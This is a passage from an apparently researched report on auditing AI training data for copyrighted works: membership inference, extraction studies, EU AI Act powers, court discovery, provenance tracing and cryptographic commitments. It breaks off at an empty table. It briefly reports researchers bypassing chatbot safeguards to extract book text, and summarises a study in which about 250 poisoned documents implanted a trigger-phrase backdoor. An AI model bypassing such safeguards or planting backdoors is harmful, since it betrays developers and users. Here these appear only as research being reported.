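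The result depends on how many of the novels the developer used. If it used only 20 of the 1,000, the test would flag 16 of those and 98 of the others, so a flagged novel would have a 14% chance of having been used. The result also depends on the false positive rate. With 200 used novels and a false positive rate of 1%, the chance would rise to 95%, but at 30% it would drop to 40%. In a real dispute, the auditor knows neither number, because the developer keeps the share of used works secret and the false positive rate is very hard to measure.

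### Testing many documents at once

A publisher with thousands of articles can combine weak evidence from all of them, using a method called dataset inference. The auditor scores the suspect documents and a set of similar documents that the developer cannot have used, and tests whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

For example, suppose training on a document shifts its score by a tenth of a standard deviation. That shift is nearly useless for judging a single document, with an AUROC of about 0.53. But with 5,000 documents in each group, the difference between the group averages would be about five times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance.

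*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical writer who discovers that a developer has used her manuscripts without consent. She can only query the model, so a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement body, obtains grey-box access and runs the test for her. The arbiter needs that access because the test's scores depend on the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.

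Two later methods don't need the probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes fine-tuning the suspect model on part of the dataset and measuring how much its answers change on the rest. They change more if the model had already seen the data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* proposes a method that also needs only the model's output, but it fails if the developer trained on less than half of the documents. Neither method is much help to a novelist who has written only three books.

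### The O'Reilly books

The best-known attempt to catch a commercial developer this way is *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025). It used 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which publishes books on programming, and divided them into 13,962 paragraphs of about 120 words. Tim O'Reilly, the second author, founded the publisher, so he had a conflict of interest. The study made use of the publisher's previews, which let anyone read the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, while the rest is behind a paywall.

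The test was a multiple-choice quiz. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased each paragraph three times. An OpenAI model then had to pick the original from the four versions. The test presented them in all 24 possible orders to control for any bias towards a particular position.

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but GPT-4o was right 78% of the time even on books published after its training data ended. Capable models can evidently tell a human author's text from a paraphrase without having been trained on the book. Rosenblat and colleagues therefore compared each model's success on books from before and after its cutoff date. In this study, AUROC measures how well the success rates separate the older books from the newer ones. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

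| Model | All text | Free previews | Paywalled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 (0.53–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.25–0.84) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.58 (0.33–0.83) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) |

Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books, though they call this finding preliminary. They also suggest that the company had relied more on non-public data since GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the confidence intervals are too wide to give this second claim much support.

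The intervals are wide because the study had few books. After exclusions, it tested GPT-4o on 19 books from before the cutoff and five from after it. That makes 95 pairs of an old book and a new one, and an AUROC of 0.82 means that GPT-4o did better on the old book in about 78 of them. One unusual book among the five newer ones would affect 19 pairs.

The subject matter of programming books also changes over time, so GPT-4o may have done better on the older books because it had learned about the software they describe from other sources, even if it was never trained on their text. Rosenblat and colleagues respond that GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff date and showed no such pattern, but they also say that Mini may be too small to memorize its training text. If so, it may also be too small to pick up changes in subject matter, which would make it a poor control. The researchers also acknowledge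 that OpenAI could have obtained some passages from users who pasted them into their questions. The study gives good grounds for asking OpenAI about the books, but it does not prove that the company trained on them.

### Why a proper comparison rarely exists

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no test of this kind can provide proof, however much it improves. Their objection concerns the false positive rate. For the novelist's book, that rate is how often the test would have flagged the book if the developer had trained the same model without it.

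To measure how often a test would wrongly flag a book as training data, someone would have to train the model repeatedly without that book. Outsiders do not have the rest of the training data or the developer's methods, and training a large model even once is very expensive. Auditors therefore run the test on other texts that the developer did not use and count how many it flags. This works only if those texts are otherwise like the book in every relevant way.

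Most studies use newer texts, as Rosenblat and colleagues did. But newer texts mention later events and cover new subjects, so a model may do worse on them for reasons unrelated to training. The false positive rate for the comparison books may also differ from the rate for the book being tested. Suppose models trained without the novelist's book have a 50% chance of doing well on it anyway, through some accident of training, but always do badly on the comparison books. The auditor would see no false positives among the comparison books and report a rate of zero, although the true rate for her book would be 50%.

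An auditor can reduce the effect of time by comparing texts from the month before the cutoff with texts from the month after. This method excludes nearly every book ever published. It may also miss real use, because a developer whose data ends in April might have last collected a particular source a year earlier. Some developers also add later material without changing the official cutoff, so the model may have been trained on texts the auditor assumes were unused.

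Dataset inference, proposed by Maini and colleagues, uses a different comparison. An author holds back unpublished drafts and tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published version. Zhang and colleagues point out that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, so it might score higher anyway. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne, and that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about the books, and the test would wrongly flag the books as training data.

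The 67% in the earlier example might satisfy a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely than not, but that figure assumed a known false positive rate of 10%. If the comparison is unsound and the real rate is 30%, the same result leaves the novelist's claim less likely than not. A regulator could still reasonably use membership inference to decide which developers to investigate first, since it can check its suspicions by other means before accusing anyone.

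### Markers planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, and the false positive rate for one of them is easy to calculate. For example, a newspaper could pick one string at random from a list of 1,000 and hide it in an article's page before publishing. Later it ranks all the strings by how well the model predicts each one. If the developer never trained on the hidden string, that string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so the chance that it ranks in the top k of N strings is at most k/N. If the newspaper counts a place in the top ten of 1,000 as evidence of training, the false positive rate is at most 1%.

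This calculation requires no knowledge of the developer's data or methods, but the newspaper must choose the string at random, and the string must not influence anything else the developer might have collected. A meaningless code that no reader sees meets both conditions, unlike a hero's name.

Meeus and colleagues had already tested how well models remember such markers. They call the markers copyright traps, after the fictitious streets that mapmakers used to draw to catch copiers. They inserted made-up passages into thousands of out-of-copyright books and gave the books to the team training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the AUROC of their best test for traps of different lengths.

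| Length of trap | Once per book | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Only long traps repeated very often left a clear trace, and strange wording worked better than ordinary prose. A 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, about as much text as the average book in the experiment, which is too much for a novelist to print. But a news site could spread the copies over many pages and hide them from readers, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler picks up hidden text.

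Developers may also remove the traps by accident when they delete repeated passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying each copy's wording slightly so that deduplication software does not detect the copies. According to the paper, a developer who knows about the traps and wants to remove them probably still can.

Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which act as a marker spread through the whole text. Software generates or rewrites the text so that it slightly favours certain words, chosen with a secret random key, and a model trained on enough of this text tends to favour them too. A company might use this method for its product descriptions, but few novelists would want software to choose their words.

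### Making a model recite a book

The remaining kind of evidence is verbatim extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage. Unlike markers and watermarks, it can work for books already in print. A model would practically never produce a long passage by chance, because the number of possible continuations grows so fast with length. In Zhang and colleagues' rough formula, the false positive rate is at most the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. An auditor who tries a million prompts therefore has weaker evidence than one who succeeds on the first attempt, and extracting a predictable passage proves little.

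In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) turned this into a measurement for whole books. They take 100 tokens from the book, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so it is usually very small. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. They count a passage as extracted if the probability is at least 0.1%. They repeat the calculation every ten characters through the book.

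Researchers applied this method to 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which could reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its opening words. With a stricter cutoff of 1%, extractable passages covered 91% of that book but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. Both books were in Books3, the pirated collection on which Meta trained the model. If Kadrey had relied on extraction alone, he might have concluded that Meta had not used his novel. The method works best for famous books, which people quote all over the web, so it is less useful to lesser-known writers, who need more help.

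To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues also ran the procedure on books published after Llama's training data ended, and on Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. They extracted only copyright notices and widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these sometimes fail. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four now-superseded systems in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini or Grok. Because the settings varied, the figures can't be used to rank the developers. Most attempts on other books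 recovered 10% or less.

Ahmed and colleagues did not know what was in these systems' training data. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, because training on the text is by far the most plausible explanation for a match that long. A developer could hardly dispute that those passages were in the training data. When they recovered only part of a book, Ahmed and colleagues made no claim about the rest.

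### How long a match has to be

Researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, because shorter matches are more likely to result from ordinary good prediction. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, to complete 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from later articles. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.5% of the training passages, but the test's false positive rate was 1.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent successes may have been ordinary good prediction. At 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages, with a false positive rate of 0.04%.

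An auditor can turn the comparison into a formal test by scoring the suspect passage and N unused passages, then counting how many of the unused ones score at least as high. Adding one to that count and dividing by N + 1 gives the p-value, a measure of how surprising the score would be if the developer had not used the passage. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), which is 0.02% with 5,000 comparison passages. With five comparison books, as in the O'Reilly study of GPT-4o, the minimum for an individual book would be about 17%.

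This test depends on a good comparison, which Zhang and colleagues say is missing. Cooper and colleagues concede that perfect matches do not always exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones. For long passages, however, the difference in probability between training text and new text can be so large that an imperfect match hardly matters. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors, leaving out the newer books' quotations from older works. Llama 3.1 70B gave no 50-token passage in the newer books a probability above about 10⁻²¹. Yet 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* consisted of passages that the model would almost certainly produce within 100,000 attempts. Those passages were at least ten quadrillion times as likely as any in the newer books, a difference that a few years'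 change in an author's style cannot explain.

By the same comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although it would almost never recite most of that text. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can therefore find much more than one who only reads its answers. But the method found almost no memorised text from *Killer Instinct*, another book in Books3.

A 2026 dispute showed how much the minimum match length matters. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words. A model could produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorised the book, and the prompts could also have supplied some of the wording.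 In 24 of its 243 results, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that a model had memorised between 20% and 51% of a book, even though the model had not produced any passage longer than 20 words from the relevant excerpt. The study also did not test its procedure on books the models could not have been trained on.

Cooper accepts that the study found some genuine extraction, including one passage of about 460 words, and thinks it plausible that models have memorised far more than anyone has discovered. Cooper went public because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study in court. An author who relied on the 90% figure could lose credibility, even if a few long passages would have been enough to show that the developer used her book.

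### The same text from a shop or a pirate site

All these tests depend on the words of a text, which are the same in a bought copy and a pirated one. Even a perfect test therefore could not show how the developer got its copy, which was the question that mattered in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

In the O'Reilly study, Rosenblat and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might have got the books they tested from the pirate library LibGen, which held all of them. This is possible, but their quiz would have given the same AUROC of 0.82 if OpenAI had bought the books, licensed them or scraped them from behind the paywall, so the score is not evidence that it pirated them instead.

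A model can recite a passage from a book without having been trained on a copy of the book. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that large web scrapes contain the same content from several sources. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both passages contain famous lines that appear all over the internet, so a company could have trained on them without having a copy of the novel.

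Small differences between copies are limited evidence of how a developer obtained a book. A pirated file may have its own misprints, and a publisher could plant a different marker in each edition. But a marker from the e-book would appear in the training data whether the developer bought the e-book or downloaded a pirated copy of it. To distinguish the two, the seller would have to put a different marker in every copy sold, and even then a marker would identify only the original buyer. Models also don't always reproduce such details exactly. Meta trained Llama on the Books3 copy of *Harry Potter*, which has the British spelling "Mum", but the version that Cooper and colleagues extracted from the model sometimes has "Mom".

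A developer may also have held two copies of the same book, as Anthropic may have done when it bought printed books after downloading pirated ones. If a model recited a chapter of such a book, the recitation would not show which copy the model had learned it from.

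## Auditing the records behind a training dataset

Auditors who want to know how a developer got a book need invoices, licences and download logs, because they cannot learn this from the finished model. Regulators and courts can compel a developer to produce these records, while a hired auditor has to negotiate for them. Anyone who gets access must then decide which of perhaps a billion documents to check and how far back to trace the source of each one.

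### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, ask a developer for the technical documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the developer's lawyers wrote it.

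This power probably covers a contract with a data broker, provided the office needs the contract to check something the Act requires, such as the developer's documentation of how it obtained its data. But Article 91 applies only to the developer and its representative. If a broker holds the only record of where its novels came from, the office can ask the developer to obtain that record but cannot use the article to order the broker to produce it.

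Article 91 makes no exception for documents under a confidentiality agreement, but Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes this as the Act's general approach, in which sensitive information is shared confidentially with narrower audiences. If an author complains three years after the office has deleted a contract, the office may have to ask for it again, and by then the developer may have lawfully destroyed it.

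If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, issued in July 2026, lists examples of the access involved, including the model's weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The examples do not include training data or contracts. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that employees' access extends to the datasets. A developer would probably reply that Article 92 concerns access to the model, which does not include its data. Article 91 therefore looks like the safer way to get the records.

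A broker may be reluctant to help the office voluntarily, because it might have to trust its customer's lawyers with its list of sources. If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, the developer can ask to see the evidence. The developer receives documents with the business secrets redacted, but a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full versions. They are not allowed to share the contents with the developer.

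### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The AI Act works similarly, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one and then a fine.

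The European Commission required more than 30 companies, which it did not name, to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that these developers had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A developer that had published a vague summary and replied to the informal questions may therefore not have received a request. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

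The AI Office has few people for this work. It had more than 140 staff before its new powers took effect, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. The office was adding 38 people at the end of July, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). A report cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

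The office may be as short of relevant expertise as it is of staff. Most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, which helps in preventing the theft of a model but is less useful for spotting a dubious licence. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent AI experts, but for this task it would need people who understand publishing contracts and company accounts.

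### Whistleblowers and complaints

Someone inside the supply chain could tell the office which contract to ask for. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and documents from people professionally connected to a developer. They can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

A confidentiality agreement does not necessarily prevent such a report. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), people who report a breach of EU law are not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause or revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe this was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive this protection. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the rules, it covers suppliers and contractors as well as employees, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly extended to breaches of the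 AI Act.

Suppose a clerk at a broker knows that a collection of novels came from a pirate library. The AI Act does not itself prohibit selling pirated novels, so the clerk would have a stronger case reporting that a developer had lied about the collection in its documentation. But the clerk may never see that documentation. A clerk outside the EU may also be unable to rely on the EU whistleblower directive, which takes effect through the laws of member states.

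The novelist herself would have to use the complaint tool, which is not anonymous. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the tool is for complaints about providers of AI systems, such as chatbots. A separate channel lets companies that build on the underlying models complain about the providers of those models. Model providers are the ones who must summarise training data, so it isn't obvious where the novelist should complain about a summary.

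### Inspection under a court order

American courts have gone further than any regulator in opening training data to outsiders. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If a party objects that the documents are confidential, the judge usually issues a protective order limiting who may read them and for what purpose. A confidentiality agreement with a supplier therefore seldom keeps a relevant contract out of the case, although the public may not get to see the contract.

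In September 2024, lawyers for Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors agreed with OpenAI on terms for inspecting its training data. The lawyers could view the data only in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access. Futurism reported that this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see it.

The New York Times and other newspapers that sued OpenAI also searched the data, using virtual machines the company provided. In a letter to the court in November 2024, their lawyers wrote that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased the search results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names. The lawyers said that without those they could not determine where the company had used the newspapers' articles to build its models. OpenAI replied that the newspapers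 had requested the change that caused the problem, and that it did not believe any files were lost. Whoever was at fault, the incident shows that data can survive when part of the record of its provenance is lost.

Courts can also obtain records that explain a developer's decisions. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, along with 88 million logs of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that when OpenAI earlier resisted producing 20 million user conversations on privacy grounds, Wang pointed to the protective order and the removal of identifying details.

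Discovery also has an advantage over Article 91, because a party to an American lawsuit can subpoena a broker directly. If the broker is abroad, the party usually needs help from a foreign court, which is slow and may fail.

But the novelist first needs a lawsuit that the judge does not dismiss and enough money to pursue it. A typical protective order lets her lawyers and experts, but not her, read the most sensitive documents. It also stops them from using what they learn to help another author. The public learned about Anthropic's book scanning from court papers only because a judge refused to keep many of them sealed.

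### What a hired auditor may see

A developer that hires an auditor decides in the contract which records the auditor may read, whether the auditor may contact suppliers, and what the auditor may publish. If a client withholds important evidence, the standard practice for financial auditors is to qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and to explain why. A data auditor could similarly report, for example, that the developer had refused to show its contracts with three brokers, which together supplied 8% of the text. Investors and lenders take a qualified opinion on a company's accounts seriously, but few customers of AI developers demand an audit of training data at all, so a developer could hire a less strict auditor.

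Readers also need to know who paid for an audit. In the New York Times case, OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a study without disclosing that they had funded it. The court granted OpenAI's motion and the plaintiffs withdrew the study, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The same concern applies to an auditor paid by the developer.

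### Tracing files back and purchases forward

Financial auditors pick entries in a company's accounts and look for the invoices behind them, which can expose invented transactions. They also pick invoices and check that each one appears in the accounts, which can expose omissions. An auditor of training data could adapt both tests and also question suppliers directly.

| Test | Starting point | What the auditor looks for | What it can reveal |
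|---|---|---|---|
| Backward trace | A random document in the dataset | An invoice, licence or crawl log | Files with no documented origin |
| Forward trace | A payment in the company's accounts | The delivery and the resulting files | Purchases missing from the data inventory |
| Direct confirmation | A supplier | The supplier's own copy of the contract | Forged or altered paperwork |

To trace a scanned novel back to its source, the auditor finds its catalogue entry, the scanning contractor's batch record and the bookseller's invoice, then checks the payment against a bank statement. The invoice should predate the training run. For a web page, the crawl log should give the address, the time and any restrictions the site had set. The auditor can compare the log with a public web archive, which the developer does not control. For a licensed article, the contract has to cover that publication,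 that period and that use.

For the forward trace, the auditor should choose payments from the bank statements or the general accounts, because the data team's own list of purchases may leave some out. If the company paid a data broker for "research services", the auditor asks what the broker delivered and looks for it in the dataset. Files may be missing for an innocent reason, such as the removal of duplicates, but the developer should have a log that shows this.

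Forward tracing cannot detect downloads from a pirate library, because nobody paid for them. Network and storage logs might show them if the developer kept those logs. Otherwise the auditor has to rely on the backward trace, in which a pirated file should stand out because it has no invoice.

The third test, confirming records with the supplier, guards against false paperwork only if the auditor controls the correspondence. In 2003 the Italian dairy company Parmalat collapsed after Bank of America revealed that a letter confirming an account with almost €4 billion was forged. The auditors had reportedly sent their confirmation request through Parmalat's own post room. A data auditor should therefore find the supplier's contact details independently and receive the reply directly.

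All of this assumes that the developer lets the auditor sample the dataset it trained on, not a cleaned-up copy. Tamper-evident records made at the time of training could help confirm that the dataset is the same one.

### Where a broker stops the trail

If the auditor's sample includes a novel from a broker's collection of 20,000 titles, the auditor can trace it only as far as the broker's invoice. The broker may truthfully confirm the sale, but that establishes who sold the file to the developer, not where the broker got it. The broker has no duty to tell the auditor more.

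The auditor should count such files separately. Suppose the auditor samples 3,000 files at random and traces 2,400 to an original source and 450 only as far as a broker, but cannot trace the other 150. The auditor can then estimate that about 15% of the dataset is traceable only to a broker, plus or minus 1.3 percentage points, and about 5% is not traceable at all, plus or minus 0.8 points. A single pass rate would hide the difference between these groups, which matters because the developer can ask a broker for more records but may have nobody to ask about a file with no paperwork.

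Better contracts could let auditors trace data further back. An audit right in the developer's contract with a data broker lets the developer, or an auditor acting for it, inspect the broker's records. It doesn't cover the broker's suppliers, because the developer has no contract with them. To reach their records, the developer would need a flow-down clause, which obliges the broker to impose the same terms on its suppliers, and those suppliers to impose them on theirs. The terms could require every seller to state and warrant the source of each file, keep the evidence for ten years, and allow auditors and regulators to see it. The auditor could then check the warranty with the publisher it names, as with a signed provenance record.

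A broker has a legitimate reason to resist naming its sources, because a developer that knows them can buy from them directly next time. The contract could solve this by requiring the broker to give the names to an independent auditor, who would tell the developer only whether they checked out. Suppliers that have closed down are harder to deal with, as are large archives that sell only on their own terms. If the data originally came from a pirate library, the people who run it will not sign any agreement.

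### The example of conflict minerals

Manufacturers have tried this kind of tracing with tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have financed themselves through these minerals, so in 2010 the US Congress required companies listed on American stock exchanges to find out whether their products contained any from there or from neighbouring countries. A phone maker may be many steps removed from a mine, so it typically sends a questionnaire to its suppliers, who question their own suppliers, until somebody names the smelter. Independent auditors then inspect the smelters, because there are only a few hundred and metal from different mines is almost impossible to tell apart once a smelter has mixed it.

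Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, studied the first conflict minerals reports from more than 1,300 companies. About 80% could not determine which country their minerals came from, and only 1% could certify that their products were free of conflict minerals. Companies with large and dispersed supply chains did worse.

Companies have since become better at identifying their smelters, but the US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2024 that the rule had not achieved its main purpose of reducing violence in eastern Congo. The office also associated the rule with a spread of violence around small, informal gold mines. Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals, so armed groups had reason to move to it.

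This record is only partly discouraging for training data. Ending a war is much harder than finding out who sold a book, and a novelist would benefit from the tracing itself. The minerals rule also shows that tracing is more practical where a supply chain narrows. Auditors could inspect aggregators and large brokers as they do smelters, so that each developer would not have to trace every archive. But strict rules for brokers could push developers towards sources that are harder to trace, much as happened with gold.

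Data is easier to trace to its origin than metal, because a novel keeps its words however many collections it passes through, while it is hard to tell which mine smelted tin came from. Sales volume is less useful for auditing data, though. An inspector can become suspicious when a mine sells more ore than it could have dug, but a broker can sell the same file a thousand times, so an auditor can't tell from its sales volume whether it got the file legally.

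### How many documents to check

Tracing a document takes time, so the auditor can check only a sample. Suppose a share p of the documents came from sources the developer did not declare, and the auditor picks n documents at random. The chance of missing every undeclared document is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the documents have the problem an auditor is looking for, a random sample of 3,000 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For any other small share p, the same confidence requires a sample of roughly 3 divided by p. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so a sample of 3,000 is as informative about a billion documents as about a million. At half an hour per document, checking 3,000 would take one person most of a working year.

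If the auditor finds nothing, the undeclared share is probably below 0.1%. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain almost a million undeclared ones, about twice the number of works in Anthropic's settlement. The formula also works only if the auditor recognises every undeclared document in the sample. If false paperwork hides half of them, the auditor needs a sample twice as large.

The auditor can find long documents with far fewer checks by sampling tokens instead of documents. Suppose a dataset of a billion documents and a trillion tokens includes the 196,640 pirated books in Books3. Those books would make up only 0.02% of the documents, so the auditor would have to check about 15,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one of them. But books are long, so they would contain about 2.5% of the tokens. If the auditor picks random tokens and traces each one to its document,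 about 120 tokens are enough for the same chance. Financial auditors use the same method when they sample individual dollars instead of invoices, which makes large invoices more likely to be selected.

It also helps to sample risky sources separately. If brokers supplied 1% of the documents, a random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 of theirs. The auditor could instead take 300 from the brokers' deliveries alone.

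An auditor who checks a sample of a training dataset is very unlikely to find a small number of planted documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In this experiment, the phrase made the models produce gibberish. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it trained on over 20 times as much data. The experiment does not establish that the number stays the same for much larger commercial models or for more dangerous behaviour.

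In a dataset of a billion documents, 250 make up 0.000025%. The auditor would need to sample about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of drawing even one of the 250, and checking them at half an hour each would take more than 3,000 working years. A sample of 3,000 would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of including one. Software that scans the whole dataset for suspicious patterns has a better chance of finding them, but the people who write it have to know roughly what to look for.

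The novelist has the same problem, because her book may be a single document among a billion. The auditor would have to randomly sample 95% of the dataset to have a 95% chance of drawing it. The novelist needs someone to search the whole dataset for her text and trace any copy they find.

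## Cryptographic and hardware proof of what a model was trained on

Anyone who searches a developer's dataset for a particular novel needs to know that the developer trained the model on that dataset and has not removed material from it since. Cryptography and secure chips can provide some of this assurance, in principle without the developer publishing any data. Researchers have made these methods work on small models and on fine-tuning, but not yet on the full training of a leading commercial model.

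### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes a hash of its dataset therefore commits to its contents, because the hash will no longer match if the data changes. The developer normally adds secret random data to each document before hashing. Otherwise, someone who guessed that a particular novel was in the dataset could confirm the guess by hashing the novel.

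With a single hash of the whole dataset, an auditor would have to read everything to check one document. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the dataset holds 2³⁰ documents, or about 1.07 billion. The developer builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes every document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
3. It repeats this until only one hash remains, which takes 30 rounds, and publishes that hash, the root.

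To prove that a novel is in the dataset, the developer gives the auditor the partner hash at each of the 30 levels, along with the novel's position and its random data. The 30 hashes are 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total, and a dataset twice as large would need only one more. The auditor hashes the novel, joins the result to the first partner, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree without seeing any other document. If the final result equals the published root, the novel was in the dataset when the developer published the root.

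But the developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. The auditor also needs evidence that links the root to the model.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model's weights. It builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which describes a way for someone to show that they did the work of training a model. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such proofs, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes several of them.

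In the version by Choi and colleagues, the developer hashes every document and derives a random seed from the hashes. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. During training, the developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals, as most developers do anyway. It then gives the verifier the checkpoints, data, code and settings.

The seed prevents a fraud in which a developer with a finished model invents an innocent dataset, then picks starting weights or a data order that happens to produce the same final weights. Because the seed depends on the data, changing one character of the data changes both the starting weights and the data order, so the developer cannot work backwards from the finished model.

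The verifier recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights. It then tests a random 1% of the documents in each segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. A model temporarily memorizes recent training data, so its loss on a document should drop most sharply at the first checkpoint after it trains on that document. The verifier also measures how far the weights moved in each segment. It retrains any suspicious segments, plus a few random ones, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the developer's checkpoint.

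The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for the original training, because they need four loss calculations on 1% of the data, each taking about a third as much compute as training on the same text. Retraining takes additional compute. Choi and colleagues tried several forms of cheating on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and identified others that their method would miss.

| Form of cheating | Outcome |
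|---|---|
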